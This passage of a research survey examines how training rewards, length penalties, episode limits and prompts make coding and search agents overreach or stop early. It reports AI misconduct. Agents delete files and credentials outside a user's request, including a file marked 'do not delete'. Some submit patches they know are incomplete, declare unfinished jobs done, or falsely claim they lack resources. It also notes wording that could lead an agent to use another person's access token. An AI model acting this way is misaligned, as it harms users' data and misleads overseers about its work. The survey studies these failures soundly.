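The rewards also reflect little of the burden that questions place on the user. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 once if the model asks anything about a clear request, however many questions it asks and whoever the user is. CLEAT penalizes questions only if the benchmark specifies a penalty. Counting questions can also miss part of the burden, because questions can get longer. In the simulated image tests, training made each question about 22 to 37 words longer when the number of questions was fixed.

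Alternatively, developers can make the penalty for asking adjustable. Li and colleagues describe SGP, a method that trains a model to respond to a stated penalty. A developer could then set a high penalty when the user is a busy executive and a low one when the user is a supervisor waiting to help. In the results they cite, SGP asked for clarification on 43% of ambiguous requests and 21% of clear ones.

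### Questions and unrequested actions

The main results of these studies are success rates, answer quality and the number of questions asked. None of these measures unrequested actions, so they don't show that training agents to ask reduces overreach. An agent could ask a good question about blank text, use the answer correctly and still rewrite `format_date`. CLARITI doesn't retrain the coding agent, so it could reduce such rewrites only through the information it passes on.

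CLEAT would assign little value to a question about scope if a broad patch would pass the tests anyway. An information-gain reward might do better. Suppose the reference solution changes only `parse_date`, and the agent asks whether to fix the other functions too. The user says no, because another team maintains them. This reply makes the reference solution more probable, so the question earns a reward even if a broader patch would also pass the tests.

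But the agent could get that reward for asking and still ignore the reply. It would learn to respect the reply only if the final score also penalized changes to the other functions. Researchers could test this by training agents with and without the penalty, then counting completed tasks and forbidden actions under authorization contracts like those Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote.

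## Length penalties and early stopping

Asking a question, running a test and rereading a file all use tokens, and developers often train agents to use fewer. Models tend to write more as reinforcement learning goes on. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, notes that longer reasoning improved the model's results, but that it also made the model more expensive to train and run, and that people often dislike long reasoning. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep output short. When the team trained a small coding agent in several rounds, versions that produced very long trajectories improved less in later rounds.

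A length penalty can train an agent to skip wasted steps, such as opening the same file twice, without changing what the user gets. It can also train the agent to skip useful tests, such as running `parse_date` on a string of spaces, which would have exposed a remaining crash.

### How developers penalize length

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts $\alpha L / L_{\max}$, where $L$ is the response's length and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a response of half the maximum length loses 0.05, whether it is right or wrong. The paper recommends keeping $\alpha$ small so that the penalty doesn't distort the original reward too much.

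Another option is a target length. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) states a target, such as 4,000 tokens, in the prompt and deducts points for each token above or below it. This discourages stopping too soon as well as continuing too long. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) compared two rewards with a target of 87 tokens. Answers averaged 135 tokens when the reward rose steadily up to the target, and 94 when any answer at or below the target earned the full length reward.

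A discount instead shrinks the reward for success as the episode goes on. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $e^{-\lambda t/T}$, where $t$ is the step at which the agent answers and $T$ is the step limit. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.78 halfway through and 0.61 at the limit, while a wrong answer always earns 0.

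Developers can also compare each attempt's length with other attempts at the same task, as Moonshot does for Kimi k1.5.

### Kimi k1.5's length reward

For attempt $i$, the calculation starts with

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}(i) - \text{min\_len}}{\text{max\_len} - \text{min\_len}}$$

where min_len and max_len are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts in the group. A correct attempt gets $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. An incorrect attempt gets $\lambda_i$ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by an adjustable weight and adds it to the usual 1 or 0 for correctness. With a weight of 1, the totals are:

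| Attempt | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.5 | 0 |
| Longest | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the shortest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is $1.5p$. If the longest succeeds with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.5q - 0.5(1-q)$, or $q - 0.5$. The longest attempt therefore has the higher expected reward only when

$$q - 0.5 > 1.5p$$

If the longest attempt always succeeds, it earns a higher expected reward than the shortest only when $p$, the shortest attempt's chance of success, is below one third. Suppose an agent can submit its first patch for `parse_date`, which works 40% of the time, or keep testing and revising until the patch always works. If these are the shortest and longest attempts, the first patch has an expected reward of 0.6 and the tested patch has 0.5, so training would teach the agent to submit the first patch even though it usually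 fails.

A smaller weight changes this a great deal. With a weight of $w$, a longest attempt that always succeeds has the higher expected reward whenever

$$p < \frac{1 - w/2}{1 + w/2}$$

The threshold is about 82% at a weight of 0.2 and about 90% at 0.1, so the tested patch would easily win. Moonshot also trains without the length reward at first, because early experiments suggested it could slow learning.

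The formula measures length only relative to the group. If the attempts range from 1,000 to 1,050 tokens, an extra 50-token check can lower the length reward by a full point. In a group whose lengths span 5,000 tokens, the same check would lower it by 0.01.

### When every attempt passes

Even when a length penalty's weight is too small to discourage steps that improve the test results, it can still discourage a check that doesn't affect them. Suppose no test for `parse_date` contains a string of spaces, and all eight attempts pass. The four that try such a string each lose 0.01 for the extra tokens. GRPO's rescaling turns this difference into an advantage of −1 for those four and +1 for the others, just as it magnifies small gaps in preference scores.

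Cursor avoids this when training its Composer 2 model by not dividing by the standard deviation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dividing would greatly magnify small differences in behavior when every attempt is equally correct. Kimi k1.5's algorithm also subtracts the group's average without dividing. In both cases, a small deduction still discourages the check, but only weakly.

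Kim and colleagues discard any group in which all the attempts passed or all failed, so length affects training only in groups with mixed results. In those groups, a passing attempt with the extra check can still score slightly lower than one without it.

### How lucky guesses preserve early stopping

An agent can also stop early when length carries no penalty. In one of Sin and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. If it has lifted two cups without finding the cylinder, a guess between the other two will be right half the time. An outcome reward gives a correct guess the same 1 point as a correct answer based on lifting a third cup.

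Looking first is still better on average, as long as the agent can recognize what it finds. But with GRPO, the agent can learn this only from attempts in which it looks. If it guesses in all eight attempts, the group contains no evidence that a third lift would have helped, so training doesn't correct the guessing.

Training can even favor guessing if continuing has its own risks. If an agent that keeps looking answers correctly in only 40% of episodes, because it misreads what it sees or runs out of steps, a guess that is right 50% of the time earns more reward on average.

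### Training agents to wait for evidence

Sin and colleagues studied early answers in three small models that process images and text. They trained the models on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes Minesweeper and finding objects on a table, then tested them on 756 new games and two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, an agent sees a large scene through a small movable window and has up to 35 moves before it must choose among eight or ten answers. In RoboQuest, it searches simulated kitchens and inspects objects.

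Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The simulator contains the rules of each game, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer from what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues call the evidence sufficient when one answer's probability reaches 95%. In RoboQuest, which has no such probabilities, they instead check whether the agent has seen everything the task requires.

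The untrained models were instructed to wait until the evidence identified the answer. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several possible answers, they answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

The training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), scores each action with a program called the teacher, which uses the exact probabilities to compare the value of answering now with the value of looking further. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose the agent's action. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, while answering scores −7.42 even if the guess is right. Once the evidence is sufficient, another look loses only a small amount to the time discount. The model samples several next steps from the same point in a game, and training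 reinforces those that score above average.

The table combines the results from all three benchmarks. It leaves out wrong answers given with sufficient evidence.

| Model | Training | Right, with sufficient evidence | Answered too early | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 18% | 69% | 10% |
| | GRPO, outcome reward | 22% | 72% | 1% |
| | RLVB | 40% | 39% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 11% | 86% | 1% |
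| | GRPO, outcome reward | 9% | 89% | 1% |
| | RLVB | 36% | 40% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 12% | 85% | 1% |
| | GRPO, outcome reward | 11% | 85% | 1% |
| | RLVB | 34% | 42% | 9% |

The models already answered too early before training. GRPO with an outcome reward barely changed how often they did so, while RLVB roughly halved it. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points with RLVB and fell by 1.0 with GRPO. Sin and colleagues' outcome reward includes the time discount, so the GRPO runs don't show what an outcome reward does without time pressure.

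These early answers fit the definition of underreach, because the models were able to look further. On the tabletop tasks, the untrained models averaged 0.1 to 0.8 steps before answering, and the RLVB models averaged 2.6 to 3.1. A typical step added about as much evidence for the trained models as for the untrained ones. Given the same amount of evidence, the trained models' answers were no more accurate, so the improvement came from answering later.

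Sin and colleagues found that rewarding only accurate lists of possible answers barely improved Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on HiddenGames, which went from 24.5% before training to 24.6% after. Using the harness to question each first answer raised the untrained models' accuracy on RoboQuest by 6 to 11 points but changed the other results by less than 2 points.

### Agents that never answer

RLVB also made some agents keep looking for too long. The trained models ended 19% of their HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained models. Nearly all of these episodes were Minesweeper games, which the trained models answered only 3% to 16% of the time. In 44 of Qwen3-VL-4B's 81 unanswered Minesweeper games, the last ten turns added no evidence.

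The reward helps explain this, because a premature answer loses several points, while a useless step incurs only a small time discount. An on-policy variant, which learns from the current model's own play, ended half of its HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 18% for the standard version of the same model. The variant was also less accurate on all three benchmarks.

A larger discount might have reduced the useless steps, but it could have brought back some of the guessing. RLVB is also hard to apply to ordinary coding work because nobody can calculate the exact probability that a patch is complete.

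### Penalties on steps and tool calls

*ASTRA* (2026) shows that the reward can strongly change how much work a tool-using agent does. If the agent solves $\hat{n}$ of a job's $n$ required subtasks with $c$ tool calls, its recall is $\hat{n}/n$ and its precision is approximately $\hat{n}/c$. Training on recall alone made the number of turns grow rapidly until training collapsed, while training on precision alone made the number of turns drop sharply.

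Precision favors unfinished work. An agent that solves one of four subtasks with one call has a precision of 1, while an agent that solves all four with eight calls has a precision of 0.5. *ASTRA* instead combines precision and recall in an F1 score, which works out to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\hat{n}}{n + c}$$

The unfinished job then scores 0.4 and the finished one 0.67, so the combined score rewards completing required subtasks despite the length penalty. In the experiments, this reward kept the number of turns between the two extremes. But it still penalizes checking the result. An agent that solves four subtasks with four calls scores 1, and a fifth call to check its work lowers the score to 0.89.

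Some penalties seem to save effort without losing useful work. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained on identical games, one with a penalty and one without. The penalized agent repeated fewer observations, revisited fewer places and finished in fewer actions. It also won far more of the games that only one agent solved. Each agent was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

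*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that penalizing tool calls heavily early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

Developers can also penalize long turns without penalizing the number of turns. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalizes a coding agent for tool errors and for responses of more than 2,048 tokens within a turn. The two penalties together lower a turn's advantage by at most 0.25, and the length penalty doesn't apply to the last turn. The agent should therefore lose little or nothing by taking a short extra turn to run a test, as long as the test run doesn't count as an error.

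### Penalizing length only after success

Kimi k1.5's formula gives long failures a lower reward than short ones. On a task where every attempt fails, it therefore trains the model to fail faster, which could discourage the persistence that a first success requires. Kim and colleagues penalize only successful attempts. An attempt that uses $n$ tokens earns 1 if it stays within a free allowance of $N$ tokens. Beyond that, it earns

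$$1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a successful attempt earns 0.93 if it uses twice the allowance and 0.86 if it uses four times the allowance. A failed attempt earns 0 at any length.

This still leaves some incentive to stop early. Suppose doubling the length raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%. The longer attempt has an expected reward of 0.79 and the shorter one 0.80, so training slightly favors the shorter one. If the extra work raised the chance to 90%, the longer attempt would have the higher expected reward, at 0.84.

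In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the penalty limited the growth in tokens without a noticeable loss of performance. They attributed 7% of the final agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified to stopping too soon and 91% to faulty reasoning. In a few failures after about 80 steps, the agent submitted a patch it had already acknowledged was incomplete, often after deciding that the task was too hard. The breakdown covers only an agent trained with the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty made giving up more common. How often the agent used tools to verify its work also changed between training rounds, but the tasks changed too.

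*Bench2Robust* (2026) discourages agents from abandoning tasks by making the reward for finishing at least as high as the maximum for not finishing. The first 12 steps carry no penalty, and each later step reduces the reward for finishing by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.3. An unfinished task earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Making the same call four or more times reduces the reward to 0, whether or not the agent finishes. This rule would penalize coding agents for rerunning the same test command after each edit, which is good practice.

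### Adjusting the penalty for difficulty

Other designs relax the penalty on hard tasks. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct attempts by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. If $\gamma$ is 1 and two of eight attempts pass, those two receive a quarter of the full penalty. *PACE* (2026) similarly scales a relative length penalty by the pass rate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, which penalizes length only in the groups with the highest share of correct answers. Its developers were responding to training runs in which accuracy collapsed as answers got shorter.

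Composer 2's penalty instead grows more slowly as the work gets longer. Cursor combines tokens, tool calls and turns into a single measure of effort, $x$, and deducts

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ control the curve. The price of a little more effort is $(1 + kx)^{-q}$. If $k$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, it falls to a tenth of its starting value by the time $x$ reaches 99, so an extra check is much cheaper late in a long task than in a quick fix.

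Cursor reports that the model learned from this penalty to make several tool calls at once, which saves time without dropping any calls. A separate penalty applies when the model leaves items on its to-do list unfinished, although a model could also avoid that penalty by listing fewer items.

Both approaches penalize extra effort most heavily on tasks that look easy, and a task can look easy because its tests are incomplete. If no test for `parse_date` contains a string of spaces, nearly every attempt passes with a short patch. A penalty based on the pass rate is then close to full strength, and under Cursor's formula, checking for that input comes while additional effort is still heavily penalized. Adding the missing test would lower the pass rate and, in designs like Apriel-Reasoner's, the penalty.

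## Episode limits and running out of context

During training, developers also limit the steps, time and tokens an agent can use in each attempt, and stop the attempt when it reaches a limit. Without limits, an agent that keeps rerunning a failing command could go on indefinitely, and every attempt ties up expensive hardware. *DAPO* (2025), a report on training a math model, notes that when a whole batch has to finish before the next update, the few longest attempts largely determine how long the batch takes.

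The limit also stops agents that are making good progress, and the trainer then has to decide how to score their unfinished work.

### A 60-step task with a 50-step limit

Suppose an agent has to make every date function in a project return `None` for blank text. Doing this carefully takes about 60 steps: 25 to read the code, 20 to edit it, and 15 to run tests and fix any failures. But the episode limit is 50 steps. In a GRPO group of eight attempts, the agent works carefully in four and reaches the limit while still testing. In the other four, it reads less, skips the tests and submits at step 40, and two of those attempts pass.

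The trainer could score the four cut-off attempts as failures, or it could test their unfinished code. Suppose three would pass that test. The trainer could also leave the four attempts out of the update, with or without counting their zeros in the group's average. Finally, it could reduce the reward gradually near the limit. In DAPO's version, scaled to 50 steps, a correct result earns 1, anything else earns −1, and a deduction grows from 0 at step 40 to 1 at step 50.

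| Treatment of cut-off attempts | Average advantage, hurried | Average advantage, careful |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reduce the reward gradually | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| Score the unfinished code | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Leave out of the update only | +0.58 | no update |
| Leave out of the update and the average | 0 | no update |

Scoring cut-off attempts as failures teaches the agent to submit early, because even a rushed patch has some chance of passing. If the agent can see how many steps remain, it can learn to work carefully and submit just before the limit. Otherwise it can only learn to hurry from the start. On a much larger task, where even hurried attempts reach the limit, all eight attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

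A gradual deduction helps when the agent could finish within the limit by wasting fewer steps. A correct patch scores 0.8 at step 42 and 0.5 at step 45, so the agent has a reason to trim its work before it reaches the limit. But the careful attempts in this example can't finish within the limit. Each scores −2, while a wrong patch submitted at step 40 scores −1, so the deduction strengthens the incentive to hurry.

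Testing the unfinished code encourages the agent to write a working patch early and then keep going. It doesn't teach the agent to recognize when it has finished, and any unneeded edits it makes after the fix get the same credit as the fix.

Leaving attempts that run over the limit out of the training updates avoids penalizing careful work directly. But if their zeros still count in the average reward, hurried attempts look good by comparison. If they don't count, nothing discourages the agent from running over the limit. Either way, the agent gets no credit for careful work on large tasks.

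Raising the limit to 80 steps would let the careful attempts finish. If all four passed, they would average +0.58 and the hurried ones −0.58, even if cut-off attempts were still scored as failures. The higher limit would also use more computing time on every attempt that is stuck.

### What math training shows

DAPO originally penalized cut-off answers, but found that this could punish sound reasoning just for being long. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary GRPO, and the model reached 30% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. Ignoring cut-off answers, which the paper calls overlong filtering, raised this to 36%. A change to the clipping rule raised it to 38%, and adding a deduction that grew with answer length raised it to 41%. The deduction began at 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at 20,480, where generation stopped. Each change built on the earlier ones, so the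 gains of 6 points from filtering and 3 from the deduction don't show which is better by itself.

Whether filtering helps depends on the length limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), filtering helped clearly at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. The paper argues that a short limit cuts off many sound answers, so penalizing them adds a lot of noise, while a longer limit cuts off fewer. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either of DAPO's methods on a number puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers, while the gradual deduction produced the shortest and so limited the model's exploration.

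Filtering can also fail badly. *EasyPPO* (2026) used PPO, which trains a critic to supply the baseline. When it excluded cut-off attempts from the training of both the model and the critic, the share of attempts that reached the limit rose toward 100%. Success among the finished attempts improved, but overall reward stayed low.

This happens because training maximizes success only among finished attempts. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, while another finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right. The second scores higher under this kind of training, although it solves only 8% of the problems, compared with 54% for the first. *EasyPPO* therefore recommends ignoring cut-off attempts when updating the model but keeping them in the critic's training, which preserves the incentive to finish. The last two rows of the table above differ in the same way.

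### Limits in agent training

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company and the Agentica team trained from Qwen3-32B. This DeepSWE is not the benchmark of the same name that Goel and colleagues used. The agent earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. The team excluded from training every attempt that reached the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout, a method it calls compact filtering.

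The team rewarded only code that the agent deliberately submitted, partly to prevent something close to overreach. An agent might fix a bug in its first ten steps without realizing it, then patch random files until time runs out. Scoring its unfinished code would reinforce the random patching along with the fix. The team also expected agents to test more thoroughly under this rule.

In a comparison using the smaller Qwen3-14B, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a run with filtering, the agent wrote less per step and took more steps. Together AI doesn't report how often agents edited unrelated files with and without the filter, so an effect on overreach is plausible but unmeasured. It also doesn't say whether the ignored attempts still counted in the baseline.

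Newer systems differ in how they treat episodes that reach a limit. The documentation for PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, a training framework, shows the agent working until it submits, reaches the maximum number of turns or times out. The framework then tests the patch, apparently even if it is unfinished. The DeepSWE benchmark is stricter and, according to Epoch AI, counts running out of context or time as a failure.

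The closest evidence that a training limit can itself cause underreach comes from *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trained a search agent with a budget of either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens and kept the other settings fixed. Under the smaller budget, many attempts kept hitting the limit. The agent's responses then became much shorter, it made far fewer tool calls, and it gave a valid answer less often. Under the larger budget, its reward generally improved.

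The reward of the agent with the smaller budget fell nearly to zero, so it hadn't found a quick strategy that sometimes worked, unlike the hurried attempts in the example. *LexiHorizon* suggests that the constant cut-offs weakened the signal that would have sustained long searches. The comparison follows agents during training, so it doesn't show that the short attempts would persist in a harness with more room.

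Agents can also reach a limit because they lose the record of what they did. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail, leaving agents with only a fragment of their history. They repeated completed work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts ran out of time. A length penalty would have discouraged the repetition but would not have restored the missing history.

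### Hurrying as the context fills

A deployed agent also has a limited context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its window, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition calls this behavior "context anxiety".

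An instruction at the start of the conversation wasn't enough to keep the model from stopping early, so Cognition added a second reminder at the end of the prompt. Cognition also turned on a window of 1 million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. This suggests that the early stopping depended on the model's estimate of its limit, not on how much text it had already read. But Cognition doesn't report how often the model stopped early with and without the larger window.

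Anthropic saw the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5. It first tried compaction, in which the harness summarizes earlier parts of the conversation so the agent can continue. According to Anthropic's post on long-running applications, this wasn't enough because the agent doesn't start fresh and may still act as if it is running out of context. Context resets worked better. The harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a written handoff of the current state and next steps. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the handoff.

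With Claude Opus 4.5, the early wrap-ups largely disappeared, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

### Controlled tests

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which require moving a stack of disks one at a time. Every solution fit within the models' token limits. The researchers counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up and claimed it lacked the resources. Anxiety-driven failures made up 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't contradict Cognition's observations, because those came from long coding sessions with tools.

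Adjusted for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 points lower when a model expressed worry about its limit. Models that did so overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. These are correlations, and a model may express this worry because it is already struggling with the puzzle.

Igbinedion and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no such worries. On puzzles with seven disks, a size left out of training, the rate of worries fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30, so the model probably couldn't have solved most of the puzzles it had quit early. With five disks, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. A version trained on all correct solutions, including those with worries, reached only 47%.

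In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested four current models as agents. They gave the models tools for summarizing their own history and warned them when the context was nearly full. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer after the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarized their history and kept working.

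Across all budgets, Opus 5.5 used the summary tool in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models. On document research with small budgets, it scored lower than when the harness summarized automatically. Some of its early answers may therefore have been underreach, though Devoto and colleagues don't report how many were incomplete. Opus 5.5 was able to use the tool, and it summarized regularly, at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, when it wasn't told to consider summarizing only once the context was 85% full.

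### Is training the cause?

For released models, the link to training limits is only suspected. If a model trained with a visible token count and lost its reward whenever the count ran out, training would favor wrapping up as the count approached zero. The model might then keep doing so in a harness that can summarize the history and continue. But none of these studies compares a released model's checkpoints before and after such training.

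The researchers' own remarks about training are guesses too. Devoto and colleagues say that Kimi K3's penalty for long attempts may have taught it to summarize early, which would be an effect of a length penalty and not of a hard limit. Igbinedion and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that training can reduce early exits, but it doesn't show what caused them. Opus 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show the cause either, since the two models differ in more than their treatment of limits.

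To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a 50-step limit and one with a 100-step limit, and then give both 200 steps. If the copy trained with the 50-step limit still submitted earlier than the other, with work left to do, the training limit would be the cause. Repeating the test with the step count hidden would show whether the model was responding to the count or had learned to hurry in general.

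### Progress files and feature lists

Some agents stop early even with an almost empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that when Opus 4.5 built a web application over several sessions, it often attempted too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half built. In the next session, it then had to work out what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that some features already worked, and declare the whole job finished.

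A larger context window might prevent half-built features, but the later sessions stopped early because they had no record of what remained. Anthropic therefore had the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later session worked on one feature, left the code in a clean state and updated a progress file for the next session.

Notes that a model writes on its own initiative may not be good enough. When Cognition replaced its own memory system with Sonnet 4.5's notes, performance fell because the notes sometimes left out important details of the task. The model occasionally spent more tokens on the notes than on the problem.

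A feature list can also enlarge the job. In Anthropic's later harness, a planning agent told to be ambitious turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification of 16 features. The request named a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviors and a test mode, and the planner added features such as music, an AI level designer and shareable links. The coding agent built a less complete application without the planner, but it will treat every feature the planner adds as required.

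## System prompts and stated limits on scope

Like the planner's specification in Anthropic's later harness, a system prompt can change how much an agent does without any retraining.

### How a prompt shifts a trained habit

The probability of each action a model takes depends on the whole conversation, including the system prompt. Adding "Change only the function named in the request" to the system prompt makes the same model less likely to rewrite `format_date` when asked to fix `parse_date`. Removing the sentence restores the earlier behavior.

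An instruction to stay within scope has less effect on an agent with a strong habit of overreaching. Suppose the instruction lowers the log-odds of an unrequested rewrite by 2. An agent that would have made the rewrite half the time now makes it 12% of the time, but an agent that would have made it 95% of the time still makes it 72% of the time. Real instructions won't shift every model by the same amount, but the example shows why the same prompt can work much better on one agent than on another.

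Training also determines how strongly a model responds to a stated limit. A reward that ignores scope does not reinforce obeying a limit such as "change only this function". If ignoring the limit sometimes turns a failing attempt into a passing one, training should weaken the instruction's effect. This is an inference from how GRPO works.

### Wording for more and less initiative

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggests wording in both directions for GPT-5, the company's flagship model of 2025. The table paraphrases its samples.

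| Situation | For more initiative | For less initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to stop | Continue until the request is completely resolved | Stop searching once you can name the exact content to change |
| Being unsure | Make the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it | Answer quickly, even if the answer may not be fully correct |
| Involving the user | Don't ask the user to confirm assumptions | If you need more time, report your findings and open questions, and continue if the user confirms |

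The prompt wording meant to reduce initiative mostly limits how much the agent reads before it acts. It doesn't prohibit changes to other code, so an agent could follow it and still rewrite `format_date`. It could also cause underreach, because it allows the agent to submit an answer it hasn't fully checked.

OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's actions with a separate threshold for each tool, which sets how unsure the agent must be before it checks with the user. A shopping agent should check if it has even slight doubt about making a payment, but should almost never ask about a search. Likewise, a coding agent should be much quicker to ask about deleting a file than about searching for text.

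The wording for more initiative also says "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". This could lead an agent that can't open a pull request because it isn't logged in to try someone else's access token. The guide's reason for not asking is that the agent can always adjust later, which is true of most code edits but not of a sent email. Cursor, which tested GPT-5 before its release, gave the model a better reason. Its prompt explained that edits appear as proposals the user can reject, so the model should make them without asking first.

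Advice on prompting GPT-5 offers some evidence about its default tendencies. OpenAI describes the model as thorough by default when it gathers context. Cursor's instruction to be thorough had worked well with older models, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks, so Cursor softened it. Cursor also found that GPT-5 sometimes deferred to the user when it could have continued, so the model needed a separate instruction to act more independently.

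The guide doesn't report how often GPT-5 overreached or stopped early with and without any of this wording, so it doesn't show that the wording works. A company may also recommend a sentence encouraging initiative because some customers want more of it, rather than because the model lacks it.

### Stating the scope and leaving it out

*Overeager Coding Agents* measures the effect of wording directly. It uses fixed rules to check each run's commands and file changes for actions outside the user's request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

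In the first experiment, Claude Code attempted two versions of 76 hand-picked scenarios. The files and grading rules were the same in both, but only one version's request included a section stating the scope of the user's consent. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0% to 17.1% (13 of 76) without that section.

In these scenarios, the model was able to stay within the limits and did so every time they were stated. Without the statement, it often failed to infer the same limits from the request and the files. Those failures are somewhat open to dispute, because removing the statement also makes the user's wishes less clear. People reviewed 25 of the runs that the rules had flagged in the study's larger test and considered six of them acceptable.

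The larger test used 500 scenarios, which a program generated from 101 examples written by experts. The scenarios varied in five ways, including the style of the request, the number of distracting files and how clearly the request stated its limits. The study collected about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of product and model. The table compares the two experiments for Claude Code. For the larger test, the study does not break down Sonnet 4.6's results by stated scope.

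| Model | 76 scenarios: scope stated | Not stated | 500 scenarios: scope stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | – | – |

In the larger test, stating the scope lowered GLM-4.6's rate by 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This result is consistent with no effect or a reduction of up to about 10 points, but not with the 17-point reduction in the first experiment. The rates when the scope wasn't stated were fairly similar in the two experiments. The main difference is that agents in the larger test often broke limits stated in the request.

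*Overeager Coding Agents* attributes the smaller effect to the choice of scenarios, because the 76 were especially sensitive to the statement. The first experiment was also less stable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the larger test, a faulty rule flagged most runs of one type of scenario, and stating the scope may not have prevented those flags. But that type made up only 3% of the scenarios, so it can't explain most of the remaining violations.

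In one run from the larger test, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent running GLM-4.6, ignored the request's explicit limits on scope. It treated a folder as temporary leftovers and deleted a file in it marked "do not delete", along with a database script that the user had to keep for legal compliance.

### Differences between products

The larger test also ran the same three models in four products. The first three columns of figures show the share of runs with an out-of-scope action.

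| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the harness, which includes the system prompt. OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, so the lower rate of overreach doesn't seem to have caused underreach.

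*Overeager Coding Agents* attributes the low rates to OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. But the researchers had turned off its confirmation mode, along with approval requests in Claude Code and Codex, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of enforced approval. Something else in OpenHands, such as its standing instructions or its tools, may have made the agent more cautious.

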